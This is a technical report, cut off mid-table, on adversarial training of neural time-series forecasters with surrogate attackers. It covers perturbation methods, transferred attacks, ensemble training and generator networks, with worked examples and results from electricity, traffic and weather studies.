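# Adversarial training of forecasting models with a surrogate attacker: convergence and robustness to transferred attacks

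## Forecasting models, perturbed inputs and training on the worst case

A forecasting model predicts the future values of a series from its recent ones, such as tomorrow's electricity load from this week's, or traffic speeds over the next hour from those of the last. Many current forecasters are neural networks, which have a well-documented vulnerability to small, carefully chosen changes in their inputs. Such changes can make the predictions badly wrong, much more so than random noise of the same size would. Adversarial training, a common defence, trains the model on inputs altered to raise its error but keeps the true future values as the answers, so that the model learns to predict well despite the alterations.

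In standard adversarial training, the developer computes the altered inputs from the model being trained. This report covers the variant in which a different model, the *surrogate attacker*, produces them. The surrogate may be a fixed stand-in for the forecaster, a group of stand-ins, or a generator trained alongside the forecaster. Much of the theory comes from image classifiers because attacks on forecasters remain less explored, as *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) notes.

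### From a series to a forecast

A forecaster $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ reads $L$ consecutive readings (the look-back window) from a series $v_1, \dots, v_T$ and predicts the next $H$ (the horizon). To get many training examples from one series, developers slide the window along it one step at a time. Example $n$ has the input $x_n = (v_n, \dots, v_{n+L-1})$ and the target $y_n = (v_{n+L}, \dots, v_{n+L+H-1})$, which gives $N = T - L - H + 1$ examples. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, set both $L$ and $H$ to 96, a standard choice. At that setting, a year of hourly readings (8,760) yields 8,569 examples, and the inputs of neighbouring examples share 95 of their 96 readings.

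A point forecaster outputs one number per future step, while a probabilistic forecaster outputs a distribution or a few of its quantiles. For example, a 0.9 quantile of 500 megawatts means the load should stay below 500 megawatts with 90% probability.

For point forecasts the usual measures are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |\hat y_h - y_h|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} (\hat y_h - y_h)^2,$$

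where $\hat y_h$ is the prediction for step $h$ and $y_h$ the true value. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 7, so an attack that ruins a single step shows up far more in the squared measure. A 10% rise in one is not a 10% rise in the other.

Probabilistic forecasts need an error measure that depends on the quantile being predicted. The quantile loss at level $q$ is $q\,(y - \hat y)$ when the true value $y$ is above the predicted quantile $\hat y$, and $(1-q)(\hat y - y)$ when it is below. For a predicted 0.9 quantile of 100, a true value of 110 gives a loss of 9 and a true value of 90 gives a loss of only 1, because a 0.9 quantile should exceed most outcomes. The *weighted* quantile loss sums these losses over all steps and series, doubles the sum, and divides it by the sum of the absolute true values. Researchers then average it over several levels of $q$. At $q = 0.5$,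 the weighted loss is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values.

Whatever the measure, *clean error* means error on unaltered inputs and *adversarial error* means error on perturbed ones.

### Perturbations

Money is the obvious motive for tampering. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes how corrupted meter readings can bias the load forecasts of a virtual power plant (many small generators and batteries that trade as one) and lead it into wrong market decisions. *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023) raises the concern that a small change to traffic flow data can make a model predict a jam where there is none and so cause needless congestion. For weather, *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) lists economic harm from false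 wind forecasts, public alarm over invented storms, and the concealment of real ones. These are all hypothetical scenarios. The nearest thing to a real case is from Paris, where an anonymous bettor made $21,398 from a $119 stake on the temperature of April 15, 2026, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Readings at the airport station used to settle such bets had jumped by 4°C and 5°C on two evenings that month, and the French weather service referred the matter to the police, as Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported. The investigation was still open in late April. No forecasting model was attacked, but if the suspicion is right, someone gained physical access to a sensor and tampered with it for money.

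A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the input, so the forecasting model receives $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, usually by capping the change to each value, so that $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$ for every $i$, also written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Su and colleagues used a relative cap, which let each reading change by at most 10% of its own magnitude.

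A cap on the size of each change still lets the attacker alter every input value, so several groups also cap how many values can change. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows changes to only a fraction $r$ of the time steps. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) limits how many parallel series the attacker can alter and bars changes to the series whose forecast is under attack. The traffic work of Liu and colleagues limits the number of sensors. Imgrund and colleagues bounded the standard deviation of the perturbation for each weather variable and fixed its mean at zero, to keep it within ordinary measurement noise. The same $\epsilon$ therefore means quite different things from one paper to the next, and raw comparisons of "error at $\epsilon = 0.1$" across papers are mostly worthless. Zhang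 and colleagues scale their $\epsilon$ by the variance of the input, which has squared units, so the permitted change also depends on how the series was normalised.

### Computing the perturbation

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers as the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

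Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, usually the MSE for a forecaster, and $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is its gradient with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry per reading, which gives how fast the loss rises as that reading rises. The sign function reduces each entry to $+1$ or $-1$ (or 0 where the gradient is zero), so every reading with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

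Such tiny changes can matter because their effects add up, and this argument applies directly to a forecaster. Suppose the prediction is a weighted sum of 96 readings, with weights of average absolute size $m$. Moving each reading by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the forecast by $96\,\epsilon m$. Random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ mostly cancel, and if the weights are similar in size, the typical shift is about $\sqrt{96}\,\epsilon m$, roughly a tenth as much. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

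Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects course as it goes:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{k} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x + \delta^{k}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The index $k$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, normally smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to it. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. When it starts from zero, it is called the basic iterative method. The steps increase the loss, despite the word "descent" in the attack's name. Su and colleagues ran 10 steps, and Zhang and colleagues ran 300.

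Both formulas contain $y$, the true future, which a live attacker does not have. Su and colleagues use it anyway, which is normal in evaluations but makes the attacker look stronger than a live one would be. Zhang and colleagues replace $y$ with the model's own prediction on the clean input and push the forecast away from that. With squared error, the loss and its gradient are then both zero at $\delta = 0$, so the one-step attack does nothing and PGD needs its random start to leave that point.

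### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly everyone now uses. They worked on image classifiers; for a forecaster it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_n\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_n + \delta_n),\, y_n\big).$$

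The *inner problem* (the maximum) is to find, for each window, the permitted perturbation that raises the error most. The *outer problem* (the minimum) is to find weights that keep this worst-case error low. If the worst-case error is small, no perturbation within the budget can cause a large error.

In each training step, the trainer takes a batch of windows, holds the weights fixed, and runs PGD to find a perturbation for each window. The forecaster predicts from the perturbed windows, and the loss compares its predictions with the recorded, unperturbed future values. The trainer then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights slightly against it. Because the weights have changed, the trainer must compute new perturbations for the next batch. With ten PGD steps, each training step takes about eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one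 in ordinary training. Using a surrogate attacker changes only the source of the perturbations; the forecaster still learns from its own errors on the perturbed windows.

The guarantee holds for the true maximum loss, which PGD may not find. A model with low loss on the perturbations PGD found may therefore have a higher loss on others. Alternating between searching for perturbations and updating the model can also make training slow or unstable.

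Goodfellow and colleagues found on handwritten digits that training perturbations must be adversarial, not just random. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed by the gradient sign method. Adversarial training, with half the loss on clean images and half on perturbed ones, reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as for the ordinary network.

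### What the attacker can see

In a *white-box* attack the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, as both formulas require. This access is plausible in weather forecasting because, as Imgrund and colleagues point out, leading AI weather models are generally open-source. Their white-box attack on Google's GenCast model fabricated extreme events by altering about 0.1% of the measurements. They altered the gridded weather state that the model reads, and assumed that someone who controlled a satellite could cause those changes. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also steered an AI weather forecast towards chosen targets by making small changes to its starting conditions.

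*Black-box* attacks don't use the target model's weights and are of two kinds. A *query-based* attacker feeds the target inputs and observes the outputs. SimBA, for example, changes the input slightly in a random direction and keeps the change if the error rises. In a *transferred* attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model with a white-box method, without querying the target, and hopes that it also works on the target.

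Attacks with less access to the model are usually weaker. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of small colour photographs correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transferred attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked large pretrained forecasters, and on one of them, TimesFM, PGD raised the error to about 50 times its clean value, far more than SimBA did. On another, TimeMoE, the order was reversed, and SimBA did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets; on one weather dataset it raised the error by 41%, against 4% for PGD. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE's internal routing between sub-networks disrupts the gradients. If so, this is a case of *gradient masking*, where gradients become useless to an attacker although damaging perturbations still exist, and a developer who tested with PGD alone would think the model much safer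 than it is.

### Where forecasting departs from image classification

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label, but a forecast is a real number, so success is a matter of degree and defining it requires choosing how much error is too much. Su and colleagues include two thresholds in their definition, one for acceptable error before the attack and one for unacceptable error after it. In practice, they report percentage increases in error, as do most papers in this area.

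A deeper difference from classification is that the best forecast can change when the input is perturbed. A cat with a few altered pixels is still a cat, so a good classifier should ignore the change, but a forecaster should respond when the latest reading goes up, because real loads and speeds do go up. In a series where the best guess for the next value is simply the last one, a perturbation of $\epsilon$ on the last reading moves the best possible forecast by $\epsilon$. A model trained to ignore that perturbation will also ignore real changes, so some loss of clean accuracy seems hard to avoid. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that the readings closest to the forecast boundary were the most vulnerable.

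Neighbouring values are also correlated, both in time and across series, so an attacker can affect the forecast for one series by altering others. In Liu and colleagues' ten-series experiments on electricity data, altering one other series raised the weighted quantile loss on the target series by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. On traffic data, altering one or three series lowered the error slightly. This can happen because the attack pulls the forecast towards a chosen false value, and the forecast may move closer to the true value on the way.

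Finally, one altered reading enters many windows. With a look-back of 96, each reading appears in 96 successive windows, moving back one place each time. Attacks borrowed from image work compute a separate perturbation for each window, so they may give the same reading 96 different false values, which no one could inject into a real meter. Su and colleagues required a single false value per reading. They adapted the older attacks by picking one of the conflicting values at random. PGD, with full access to the weights, then raised the MSE on electricity-transformer data by only 4.6% on average over four forecasters. Their own method, which adds up the gradients from every window that contains the reading, raised it by 10.9%. That method still relies on hindsight, because some of those windows contain readings that arrive after the false value must already be in place.

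*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to live conditions. Its white-box attacker sees only a rolling buffer of recent household power data and attacks under 10% of time steps, yet it raised the error on those steps by up to 2.42 times. It chooses the steps by the width of the forecaster's prediction interval. *INTARG* describes them as moments of high confidence, but its rule selects unusually wide intervals, which normally indicate low confidence, so it is unclear why the selection works. A forecaster trained on separate worst cases for every window faces a stronger attacker than one who must commit to a single false value per reading. This mismatch is fairly safe for adversarial training, though the forecaster may lose clean accuracy by learning to withstand perturbations that nobody could carry out.

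## How a surrogate model produces perturbed inputs

The simplest surrogate attacker is a second forecaster, $g_\phi$, that performs the same task as the forecaster $f_\theta$ but has its own weights $\phi$. The developer perturbs input windows to attack $g_\phi$, then feeds them to $f_\theta$. The gradients all come from $g_\phi$, so the attack needs no access to the forecaster's weights. However, a perturbed window that ruins the surrogate's forecast may do much less harm to the forecaster's.

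### From training data to a perturbed window

A surrogate is useful only if its error grows in roughly the same input directions as the forecaster's, so it needs similar training data. An outside attacker has to find such data, or query the target many times and train on its predictions. Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, allow for both. A developer who wants to harden their own model reuses its training set. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, also advise giving the surrogate a similar architecture and settings.

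Most attacks raise the MSE between the surrogate's forecast and the true future, and a few raise the MAE instead. When the horizon is a single time step, both losses give the same one-step attack because their gradients have the same signs. Over a longer horizon, the MSE gives more weight to the time steps where the surrogate's error is already largest.

The attacker then runs ordinary PGD, except that each step follows the surrogate's gradient, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(g_\phi(x + \delta^{k}), y)$, instead of the forecaster's.

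Many transferred attacks add momentum by keeping a running total of past gradients, $m^{k+1} = \mu\, m^{k} + \nabla_x\mathcal{L} / \|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_1$, and stepping along the sign of $m$ instead of that of the latest gradient. This makes the direction steadier and should make the attack depend less on features specific to the surrogate. Momentum hardly changes the attack's effect on the surrogate itself. When Su and colleagues ran ten steps on the electricity-transformer data, with a single false value per reading, the average MSE rose by 6.3% without momentum and 6.4% with it.

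After each step, PGD projects any perturbation that exceeds the budget back onto it. If the budget is relative to each reading, a reading of zero cannot change. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) instead enforces the limit by adding a penalty to the loss, $-\beta \log(\epsilon - \|\delta\|)$, which grows without bound as the size of the perturbation $\delta$ approaches the budget $\epsilon$.

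Finally, the trainer updates the forecaster on the perturbed window, as in standard adversarial training. Many forecasters rescale their inputs. If the surrogate and the forecaster do so differently, the trainer has to convert the perturbation back to the units of the original series, or the perturbation budget changes.

### The unknown future

A developer can use the true future $y$ in the attack loss, because every training window comes from the past and its outcome is already recorded. A live attacker does not yet know $y$ and has to replace it, for instance with the model's own clean forecast. Zhang and colleagues did this, and *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also proposes it.

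This stand-in for the answer is a *surrogate target*. It differs from a surrogate model, which stands in for the forecaster. Liu and colleagues used both in their 2022 traffic study. Their surrogate target, which they call a "surrogate label", is the model's forecast plus random noise of at most a tenth of the budget. They added the noise to vary the direction of attack, but it also gives the first step a gradient to follow, as PGD's random start does.

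Either substitution can be made without the other, so there are four cases. Liu and colleagues measured three of them on speed data from 325 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The target was Graph WaveNet, a forecasting model with a mean absolute error of about 2.0 on unperturbed inputs.

| Gradients from | Target in the attack loss | Who is in this position | MAE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
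| The forecaster | True future | Developer, standard adversarial training | 6.47 |
| The forecaster | Its own clean forecast | Live attacker who has the weights | 6.13 |
| A surrogate | True future | Developer, training with a surrogate | not measured |
| A surrogate | The surrogate's clean forecast | Live attacker without the weights | 4.56 |

When the attacker lacked the true future values, the damage (the rise in MAE over its clean value) was only about 6% smaller. When it also lacked the forecaster's weights, the damage fell by another 38%. The comparison is rough because the forecaster in the first row was a retrained copy and the attackers in the other two rows also had to estimate the most recent readings, but the choice of model seems to matter far more than the choice of target. Liu and colleagues report the second row as a "67.8%" degradation because they divide the rise by the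 error after the attack. Dividing by the clean error, as Su and colleagues do, gives 211%.

The true future probably matters more when the budget is small. Suppose the clean forecast is 100 and the true value is 97, an error of 3. An attack that moves the forecast by 10 raises the error to 13 if it goes up and to 7 if it goes down. An attack that can move the forecast by only 2 raises the error to 5 if it goes up, but reduces it to 1 if it goes down. The traffic attack had a very large budget, half the full range of speeds at a tenth of the sensors, so a guess at the future was enough. Su and colleagues worked with much smaller effects and used the true future even for transferred attacks. Their attacker lacks the target's weights but knows the true future, which is an odd combination for a live attacker but suits a developer.

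Some attacks don't need the true future values because they have a different goal. Chen and colleagues push the load forecast up or down, as the attacker chooses. In the attack they finally ran, Liu, Jiang and colleagues steer the forecast towards random noise with the same mean and spread as the input, using queries instead of a surrogate model. Su and colleagues tested another method as a baseline, which trains a small classifier to predict which direction will do more harm. It raised the average MSE on the transformer data by 0.8%, compared with 6.1% for the one-step attack that uses the true future, though it also leaves some windows unaltered.

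### A two-reading example

A perturbation computed on a surrogate can change the real forecast less than one computed on the forecaster itself. Suppose the forecast is $\hat y = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is the latest reading and $x_2$ the one before it, and an attacker can change each reading by at most $\epsilon$. An attacker who knows these weights can raise the forecast by at most $0.9\,\epsilon$, by adding $\epsilon$ to both readings. An attacker who has only a surrogate with weights 1.1 and $-0.2$ adds $\epsilon$ to $x_1$ and subtracts $\epsilon$ from $x_2$, because that raises the surrogate's forecast most. This perturbation raises the real forecast by $0.6\,\epsilon - 0.3\,\epsilon = 0.3\,\epsilon$, a third of the maximum.

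This can happen even when the surrogate is a good model. For readings of 102 and 100, the forecaster predicts 91.2 and the surrogate 92.2. When the two readings are equal, the predictions are the same, because each model's two weights sum to 0.9. Neighbouring readings in a real series are usually close, so the models make similar predictions on ordinary data, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal the problem. The attack increases the difference between neighbouring readings, which makes the models' predictions differ more.

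The general case takes two lines. Let the forecaster have weights $w_i$ and the surrogate weights with signs $s_i$. The best perturbation gives every reading the sign of its own $w_i$ and shifts the forecast by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, while the surrogate's perturbation is $\delta_i = \epsilon s_i$ and shifts it by $\epsilon \sum_i w_i s_i$. The fraction of the attack that survives the transfer is therefore

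$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i |w_i|} = 1 - 2D,$$

where $D$ is the share of the forecaster's total absolute weight that lies on readings where the surrogate has the wrong sign. In the example $D = 0.3/0.9 = 1/3$, so $\rho = 1/3$. At $D = 1/2$ the attack does nothing, and beyond that it moves the forecast the wrong way. If the surrogate's signs are unrelated to the forecaster's, 96 readings of similar weight give a $\rho$ of around $\pm 0.1$, which is no better than random noise of the same size.

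The formula uses only the signs of the surrogate's weights, not their sizes. The surrogate's small error on $x_2$, a weight of $-0.2$ where the forecaster has $0.3$, therefore weakens the attack on the forecaster as much as a large one would. The sizes do matter if the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead of each entry. The best perturbation is then proportional to the surrogate's weights, and the surviving fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two models' weight vectors, which is 0.8 in this example.

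For a neural network, $w_i$ is the derivative of the forecast with respect to reading $i$ at the given window. The ratio then varies across windows and forecast steps, and it is accurate only for changes small enough that the network behaves almost linearly.

With squared error, the attack pushes the surrogate's forecast away from the true value, which can reduce the forecaster's error if the two models err on opposite sides. Suppose the true value in the example is 92 and the budget is 2. The surrogate's forecast of 92.2 is slightly too high, so the attack raises it, with $\delta = (2, -2)$. The forecaster's prediction of 91.2 is too low, and the same perturbation raises it to 91.8, reducing its error from 0.8 to 0.2. The worst perturbation for the forecaster, $(-2, -2)$, would have raised its error to 2.6.

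The example also shows how training on a surrogate's attacks could fail to make a forecaster more robust to other attacks. The perturbation $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ shifts the forecast by $(w_1 - w_2)\,\epsilon$, so training can eliminate its effect by changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.45 and 0.45. This adds little error on clean data because neighbouring readings are similar. However, the worst perturbation for the forecaster still shifts the forecast by $0.9\,\epsilon$, as it did before training. A developer who tested only with the surrogate could therefore mistake this for a complete defence.

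### A substitute forecaster: the learn-and-attack study

In 2019, Chen and colleagues gave one of the first demonstrations on forecasters. They trained three small neural networks to predict Switzerland's hourly electricity load. The first was a plain feed-forward network, the second was a recurrent network, which reads the window one step at a time, and the third was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory. They used data from January 2015 to May 2017, with 80% for training. The inputs included past loads, calendar information and temperature forecasts for the main cities.

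The hypothetical attacker can alter only the temperature forecasts, because grid operators often get these from an outside service. In the "learn and attack" method, the attacker knows the operator's model family and has historical data, but doesn't have the model's weights and can't query it. The attacker trains a surrogate from the same family, finds temperature changes that push the surrogate's forecast up or down, and feeds the altered temperatures to the operator. A second attacker, used for comparison, has no surrogate and instead estimates the real model's gradient by querying it with each input nudged slightly up and down and recording how the forecast changes.

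The results below are for changes of up to 4°F. The error measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the true load.

| Forecaster | Clean error | Learn and attack | Attack by queries | Damage by learn and attack, relative to queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% | 97% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% | 82% |
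| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% | 73% |

The last column divides the rise in error under the transferred attack by the rise under the query attack. This ratio is a rough counterpart of $\rho$, because the query attack follows the real model's gradient and, on the recurrent network, did about as much damage as a white-box attack. By this measure, most of the attack's effect transferred to the real model. But the test was about as favourable to the attacker as possible, because the substitute came from the same model family and used exactly the same training set. Chen and colleagues warn that less data, or different data, could weaken the attack, and they did not try a substitute from another family.

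They also ran the false forecasts through a simulated power system with seven generators. A 4°F temperature perturbation could change the forecasts by over 1,000 megawatts, on loads of 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts. When the learn and attack method lowered the forecasts over ten weeks, the system had to cut off some demand on 27% of days, and on 90% of days the scheduled generators could not follow the steepest changes in the real load. These percentages are illustrative because the simulation had no transmission network and only a thin reserve.

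On a laptop, training took between 13 seconds and two and a half minutes, depending on the network, and computing each perturbation took 0.13 to 0.58 seconds. A follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), used queries instead of a substitute model. Querying requires two forecasts per altered input at every step but no historical data.

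### Several surrogates at once

An obvious way to protect an attack from one surrogate's mistakes is to use several. The attacker maximises a weighted sum of their losses,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_j a_j\, \mathcal{L}\big(g_j(x + \delta),\, y\big),$$

so each step follows the combined gradient of all the models. In the two-reading example, add two more surrogates with weights $(0.5, 0.4)$ and $(0.7, 0.2)$, and let the attack raise the average of the three forecasts. The average weights are about 0.77 and 0.13. Both are positive, so the attack recovers the forecaster's own worst perturbation, and $\rho$ rises from 1/3 to 1.

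This works because only one of the three models has the wrong sign on $x_2$. If all the surrogates share a mistake, perhaps because they have the same architecture, adding more like them won't remove it, so variety matters more than number. The computation grows with the number of models, since every step needs a forward and backward pass through each. Su and colleagues apply a similar idea to a single surrogate by accumulating gradients over all the windows that contain a reading, since a direction that works on many windows is less likely to be an accident of one window.

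### Generator networks

All the attacks described so far solve a new optimisation problem for every window. A generator network instead learns once, during training, to map clean windows to perturbations. After that, it produces each perturbation in a single forward pass, without gradients or queries.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, trained such a network to imitate nVITA, an existing attack on forecasters that changes only a few values per window, and in this study only one. nVITA chooses its changes by differential evolution, which mutates and recombines a population of candidate changes and queries the target to find which ones harm its forecasts most. Xiao and colleagues ran nVITA on 100 windows and recorded which time step it altered and by how much. They then trained the network, a small convolutional one, to predict both. For a new window, the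 network picks the time step it scores as most sensitive and adds the predicted change.

The generator that imitates nVITA is faster than the original but mostly weaker. It takes under a second per window, whereas nVITA takes 3.5 seconds on a German electricity series and up to 16 seconds on oil prices. Xiao and colleagues measured strength by the forecaster's relative error, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a forecaster that always predicts the mean. On the electricity series, at the larger of two reported budgets, nVITA raised a convolutional forecaster's error from 0.59 to 0.92, while the generator raised it to 0.71. Across three forecasters, the generator increased the error by only 23% to 44% as much as nVITA did, so their description of the two as comparable seems to overstate the generator's strength. The generator was stronger than nVITA on New Zealand temperatures for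 two of the three forecasters at the smaller budget. Neither attack had much effect on oil prices. On oil prices and exchange rates, the generator selected the same time step as nVITA at most a fifth of the time. Multiplying the generator's output by 1.75 makes it stronger, but only because the perturbation is larger.

A developer would need a reason besides speed to use this generator, because the one-step gradient sign attack took about 0.004 seconds and raised the electricity error of the same convolutional forecaster to 1.30. That attack alters every value in the window. It also needs gradients, which is a serious obstacle for an outside attacker but not for someone who trained the surrogate.

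*GENADA*, from August 2026, is a more ambitious generator, though Baronov and colleagues built it for classifying time series, not for forecasting. Instead of copying another attack, the generator $G$ learns directly from a frozen target model. In training its perturbation is

$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(G(x)),$$

which stays within the budget automatically, since tanh lies between $-1$ and $1$. The classifier's loss on $x + \delta$ then supplies a gradient that passes back through the frozen classifier into the generator's weights. In use, the sign function replaces tanh, so every value moves by the full budget. An iterated version applies the generator several times in smaller steps.

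Baronov and colleagues tested single-pass and iterated generators on three two-class datasets and three classifiers. They measured the *fooling rate*, the share of predictions that the attack changed. Averaged over the nine combinations, the single-pass generator reached 71% and the iterated one 74%, compared with 80% for ten-step gradient attacks and 48% for one-step attacks. The single-pass generator beat the ten-step attack in three of the nine cases. The generators' averages are somewhat inflated because each figure is the best result among several generator architectures. The generators were the fastest attacks in a plot of time against strength, but the paper gives no numerical timings.

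A second version of GENADA needs the target's gradients only once, when an iterative attack computes perturbations for the training set. It stores these perturbations and trains a generator to reproduce them. One of the generator architectures produced stronger attacks than the original on two targets, although Baronov and colleagues call the original's strength a hard upper limit for the copy. They also prove that the single-pass generator's average shortfall from the best possible attack is at most $L\eta^2/2$ plus a term for incomplete training. Here $L$ bounds how quickly the loss gradient changes, and some generator of the chosen type can match the best perturbation to within $\eta$. The proof assumes that $\eta$ can be made arbitrarily small, so it doesn't establish how small $\eta$ is for a particular type of generator, which is most of what a developer would want to know.

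Carrying this method over to forecasting brings back the unknown future. The generator receives only $x$, so it cannot tell on which side of the true value the clean forecast will fall, even if its training loss uses the true value. For squared error the average loss over all futures that could follow a given window is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\delta) - y)^2 \,\big|\, x\big] = \big(f(x+\delta) - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y \mid x),$$

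and only the first term depends on $\delta$. The best the generator can do is push the forecast away from the expected future, which is roughly what a good forecaster predicts on the clean window. In effect it learns to attack a surrogate target. Classification mostly escapes this, because the input usually settles the label. A developer can restore the lost information by giving the generator the true future as a second input during training.

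## Training on attacks computed once, from a fixed surrogate, or afresh at every step

After choosing an attacker, a developer must choose when to run it. Perturbing the training data once, before training starts, takes the least compute. The developer can also compute perturbations in advance from surrogates whose weights stay fixed. Standard adversarial training instead attacks the forecaster itself at every training step. With ten-step PGD and 50 passes through the training data (50 *epochs*), that takes 500 attack steps per window, while an attack computed once takes ten. But a stored perturbation stays the same as the forecaster's weights change, so it stops being the worst case. Training can make it harmless while other perturbations remain as damaging as before.

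### Templates applied before training

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, used the approach that requires the least computation. Their forecaster was a small neural network that predicted the next day's average load from the past week's 168 hourly loads. They trained it on data from 2004 and 2005 for one zone of a public competition dataset and tested it on data from 2006. On clean data, its average error was 7.6% of the true load.

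Unlike the standard method, Tang and colleagues' "accelerated" adversarial training perturbs the training data only once, before the first iteration, and replaces the search for a damaging perturbation with simple templates. A scaling attack multiplies a run of consecutive readings by a constant, a ramping attack gradually raises a run of readings and then lowers them, and a random attack multiplies scattered readings by a constant. None of these needs a gradient, so the method uses no surrogate model. Tang and colleagues argued that the search matters less in forecasting than in image recognition because any change to a forecaster's input changes its output. The premise is true, but the search is meant to find the most harmful changes, and a template can be far from those.

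They tried many settings of each template and discarded any that raised the clean error above 10%, which ruled out about three-quarters of the settings in their tables. From the rest they picked the ones that did best under attack:

| Template | Readings altered | Change | Clean error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 7.6% |
| Scaling | The latest 2 | Doubled | 9.8% |
| Ramping | The latest 12 | Raised by up to 20% | 9.8% |
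| Random | 10%, scattered | Raised by 80% | 9.7% |

The defence made ordinary forecasts nearly 30% worse, and stronger templates worsened them far more. For example, doubling the latest ten readings during training raised the error on clean data to 24.6%.

In return, all three hardened forecasters beat the ordinary one under strong attacks, including attacks from templates they had not trained on. They did slightly worse under weak attacks. Tang and colleagues published these errors only as graphs. The results probably make the method look better than it is, because they chose the settings and tested them on the same 2006 data, and because every test attack was a template. An attacker with gradients or a surrogate would not restrict themselves to templates.

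Training on stored perturbations from a real attack does not ensure robustness either, at least for image classifiers. In cascade adversarial training, the developer runs an iterative attack on one trained classifier and adds the resulting images to the training set of a second. The second classifier also trains on single-step attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that the second classifier labelled 16% of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with over 70% for standard adversarial training at the same perturbation budget. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the use of stored perturbations may not explain all of this large gap.

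### Ensemble adversarial training

The best-known method with fixed surrogates was developed in response to a failure of training on fresh attacks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) worked on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where developers at the time had enough compute only for single-step attacks. They showed that a classifier trained on single-step attacks against itself can reach a low training loss either because it becomes robust or because its loss surface curves near each image, so that the gradient points in a direction useless for the attack.

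The second is gradient masking, which they found in a hardened version of Inception v3, a standard image network. The single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the hardened one. The hardened network misclassified 26.6% of images attacked using its own gradient and 36.3% of images attacked using the gradient of a different network, Inception v4. This reversal is a warning sign, because a transferred attack should normally be weaker. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the error to 64.8%.

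If the perturbations come from a frozen network, the classifier being trained cannot weaken them by distorting its own gradient. So for each batch, Tramèr and colleagues picked a source at random, either the classifier or one of two or three frozen networks. They ran a single-step attack on that source, replaced half the images with the perturbed versions, and updated the classifier. With two frozen networks, only about a third of the batches need an attack on the current weights, since the developer can compute the frozen networks' gradients in advance.

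Tramèr and colleagues did not use this shortcut, and training took 280 epochs instead of 187. They attributed the extra epochs to the harder examples and the smaller batches they had to use.

The table gives error rates for Inception v3. The last column is the highest error rate over 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training.

| Source of training attacks | Clean | White-box, single-step | Worst transferred |
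|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
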